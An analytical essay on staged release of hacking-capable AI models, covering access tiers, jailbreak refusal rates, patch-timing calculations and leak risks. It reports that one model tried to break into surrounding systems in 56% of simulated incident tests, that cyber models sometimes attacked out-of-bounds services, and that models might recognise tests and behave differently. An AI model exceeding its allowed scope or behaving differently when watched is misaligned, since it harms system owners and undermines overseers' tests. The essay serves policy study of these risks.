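*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes Project Glasswing as a way for vetted users to get abilities that Anthropic's public models might block. In October, Anthropic folded the project into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers. Google similarly offers Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders without the usual restrictions on hacking.

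The US government chose the first users of GPT-5.6. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the organisations the government approved could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra after a delay. It warned on August 7 that the model might be Critical, and three days later it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer risky requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that delaying Astra and releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber both fit the Preparedness Framework, because the framework governs how capable a model is rather than who gets to use it.

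OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, to strengthen its training environments. It held back larger runs for future versions longer and restarted the main one on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

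These conditions for release covered the safeguards and the model's behaviour, but did not require defenders to have repaired anything. The schedule also left defenders little time for repairs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ordinary paying customers would get the model within days of the first organisations receiving it.

Access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities widened much more slowly. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow, and in November was still extending early access to more organisations and individual researchers. Attackers could soon open an account and use the same underlying model, so defenders' head start depended on the public safeguards.

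Those safeguards were better than Sol's but not perfect. If an attacker tried ten jailbreaks, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would still have to avoid the classifiers and account checks. But an attacker who succeeded would have a much stronger model than Sol, since Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems and Sol solved 34.

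The latest of these releases, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised security research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates it Critical. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, so a Critical rating doesn't mean a model can break into every system.

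OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasises that the model stays within the limits researchers set. OpenAI tested this by giving the model difficult assignments near services that were easy to attack but out of bounds. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations when it included the instructions. However, the company remains concerned that a model could recognise a test and behave differently.

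OpenAI restricts who can use GPT-6 Cyber and, by default, requires customers who connect their own software to the model to do so from approved networks. As GPT-6 Cyber arrived, OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had been released about three months earlier, to everyone in Daybreak Red.

### Whether repairs arrive in time

A head start protects a system only if its owner installs the repair before attackers can find the same flaw. Let *F* be the time defenders need to find the flaw, *R* the time to write and release a repair, *I* the time until a particular owner installs it, and *L* the time before attackers can freely use a comparable model. The owner is protected in time if

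*F* + *R* + *I* < *L*

Open-weight models give a rough estimate of *L*. In AISI's comparison, they are 4 to 7 months behind closed models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates a lag of about four months in general ability. AISI's estimate is the better guide here because it measures hacking directly.

If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview would be due between August and November 2026, and one comparable to Astra between early January and early April 2027. Both estimates are uncertain. Open-weight developers may take longer to match an unusually large improvement, and attackers could close part of the gap sooner with a better scaffold or a larger token budget.

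The time to install repairs varies much more. Suppose defenders take two months to find a flaw and release a repair, and half of the machines still unrepaired then install it in each period shown below.

| Half of the remaining machines install the repair every | Still unrepaired if attackers catch up after 4 months | Still unrepaired if attackers catch up after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6% | 0.1% |
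| 1 month | 25% | 3% |
| 3 months | 63% | 31% |

The same head start could protect nearly all users of a program that updates itself but leave much of an industry exposed if its machines rarely receive updates. Zhuo and colleagues note that some infrastructure relies on barely maintained components, such as software built into devices. If nobody maintains a component, *R* has no limit and a longer head start won't help.

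Firefox is close to the best case, because it has an active security team and can send fixes to millions of users. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity. Help Net Security and Riley report that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, says owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI announced. The more cautious account is safer to rely on, and even a released fix protects only the users who install it.

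The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. An attacker with an ordinary account on a machine could use such an exploit to take full control of it. A similar study with GPT-5.6 Sol in July produced less than a fifth as many exploits. A kernel fix has to reach many kinds of servers and devices, so it will probably take longer to install everywhere than a browser update.

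The researchers also worked on a critical flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool. Many programs include such tools, and each program's developer may have to release its own update before users are safe, which adds another delay between the first repair and the last.

Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack machines that still run the old one. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so a weaker model may be able to do it. Since the time from disclosure to exploitation has already fallen to days, an owner who installs repairs slowly may lose the head start long before an open-weight model matches the one that found the flaw.

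Defenders also have to find the same flaws attackers would. Firefox's developers had already used several generations of frontier models to improve the browser, yet GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 serious flaws. The earlier models may have been unable to find some of these, but they may have missed others that they were capable of finding. Attackers using similar models could find those.

Repeated searches can reduce this risk. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a program, and each search independently has a 50% chance of finding each one. Defenders would miss 50 flaws on average after one search, and about three after five searches. But an attacker may need only one missed flaw, and further searches would help less if some flaws are much harder to find than others.

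A large company can afford to search on this scale. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the Linux project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. Few volunteer projects could pay for a comparable search, although The Vanguard USA also reports that OpenAI is providing free computing for work on open-source software.

Attackers can afford many failures too. An attempt that costs $85 and succeeds 1% of the time costs an average of $8,500 per success, which is profitable if the average victim is worth more than that to the attacker. Zhuo and colleagues argue that this makes small and unusual systems worth attacking, because attackers no longer need an expert's time for each one. Defenders who use a head start only to protect the most popular programs would leave many of these systems exposed.

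### When ability grows after release

A staged release relies on what the developer has learned by the time access widens. If someone later builds a much better scaffold, or the model learns to write better exploits through use, the larger group gets the new ability immediately, so the developer needs to be able to narrow access again.

A developer can restrict a hosted model with fixed weights without withdrawing it completely. It can limit the tools or token budget available to most users, block a type of request, or reserve some work for vetted accounts. OpenAI already makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and uses monitors that can stop a task while it is running. Developers can use these measures to respond quickly to a new ability, provided they notice it.

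Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June shows that a developer can withdraw a released model for everyone. The drawback was that defenders also lost access for over two weeks. But Anthropic acted in response to a jailbreak rather than evidence of a new ability, so the case doesn't show that a developer would recognise a real gain in ability and act in time.

Developers have also paused training, which delays future models but doesn't take an ability away from people who already use a released one. The Insider reports that in late September, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, after a series of incidents with its agents. OpenAI resumed training in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet.

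Access is harder to narrow the longer customers have had it. A company that has built its security work around a model may be left unprotected if the developer withdraws it. Developers could reduce this problem by announcing in advance which test results would lead to restrictions, and by keeping an older version available as a fallback. They would also need access tiers that they can adjust separately, so that a problem in the public version doesn't cut off every defender.

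Restoring an earlier checkpoint of a model that keeps learning would also erase useful things that customers had taught it. If each customer had a separate copy, the developer would have to decide which copies to restore, and security professionals' copies would probably need the closest attention.

Ordinary updates already pose a related problem, because training on conversations with trusted users could teach the next model to attack as well as defend. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers opt out of having their data used for training. Opting out protects their secrets and could also keep some of their techniques out of a later model that more people can use.

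None of these measures works once the weights have been downloaded, so publishing the weights needs a larger safety margin than the other stages. The margin has to allow for every improvement users might later make to the model, including through further training.

### Excluded defenders and trusted users who leak

Staged release favours organisations that developers already know. Large technology companies can apply for access and assign staff to use it, while volunteers and small security firms may have to wait. Access can also depend on nationality. The US government chose the first users of GPT-5.6, and its June order would have barred foreign defenders from using Anthropic's models.

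Even some defenders with access consider it too limited. Security researchers told TechCrunch that Daybreak Blue's restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed. OpenAI partly accepts this objection, and in its cybersecurity action plan it rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest abilities to a few selected organisations.

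Supporters of giving a few people early access can reply that the resulting repairs benefit people who never use the model. If a vetted researcher finds a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the fix gains. This is a good reason to start with people who maintain common software. Early access for researchers does much less for a hospital with a badly configured network, because no outside researcher will fix that. OpenAI is creating a separate Daybreak Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure and has announced a $1 billion initiative to support them. Whether this helps the smallest organisations will depend on whether they get people to do the work as well as access to a model.

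Each new group of trusted users also increases the chance of a leak. Thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If one in 1,000 misused their access or lost control of their account each year, there would be about three cases a year among 3,000 users. Developers can learn more about a model from a larger trial, but it is also harder to secure.

OpenAI's login requirements, approved networks and monitoring make stolen accounts less useful. The company can close an account once it notices a problem, but it can't take back what the model has already produced. An unpublished exploit stolen from a defender works without the model, and a list of unrepaired flaws could be more useful to an attacker than access to the model. Customers need to protect these results as carefully as their passwords, and fixing the flaws quickly limits how long the results remain dangerous.

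### Attackers with their own models

Access rules have no effect on attackers who don't need the developer's permission. Zhuo and colleagues argue that the rules fail once a model becomes widely available, which can happen when people publish its weights, steal them or develop a similar model independently.

This is a strong argument against relying on access rules permanently, but a head start is meant to be temporary. A delay of 4 to 7 months helps against attackers who depend on open-weight models, if defenders install repairs during that time. It does little against a state that can train a comparable model itself. In that case, *L* may be zero or negative, and defenders need access quickly just to catch up.

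Zhuo and colleagues similarly want defenders to develop offensive AI, so that they can predict attacks instead of waiting for them. In February 2026, they suggested that agents might not routinely discover zero-days but could still cause great harm by attacking many systems cheaply. GPT-6 Cyber's later results suggest that this view of zero-days was too cautious, and they strengthen the case for giving such tools to defenders.

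Theft of a more capable model does more damage, because the attacker gets its abilities without waiting for open-weight models to catch up. A developer who gives defenders such a model therefore has to protect its weights better than those of the model it replaces.
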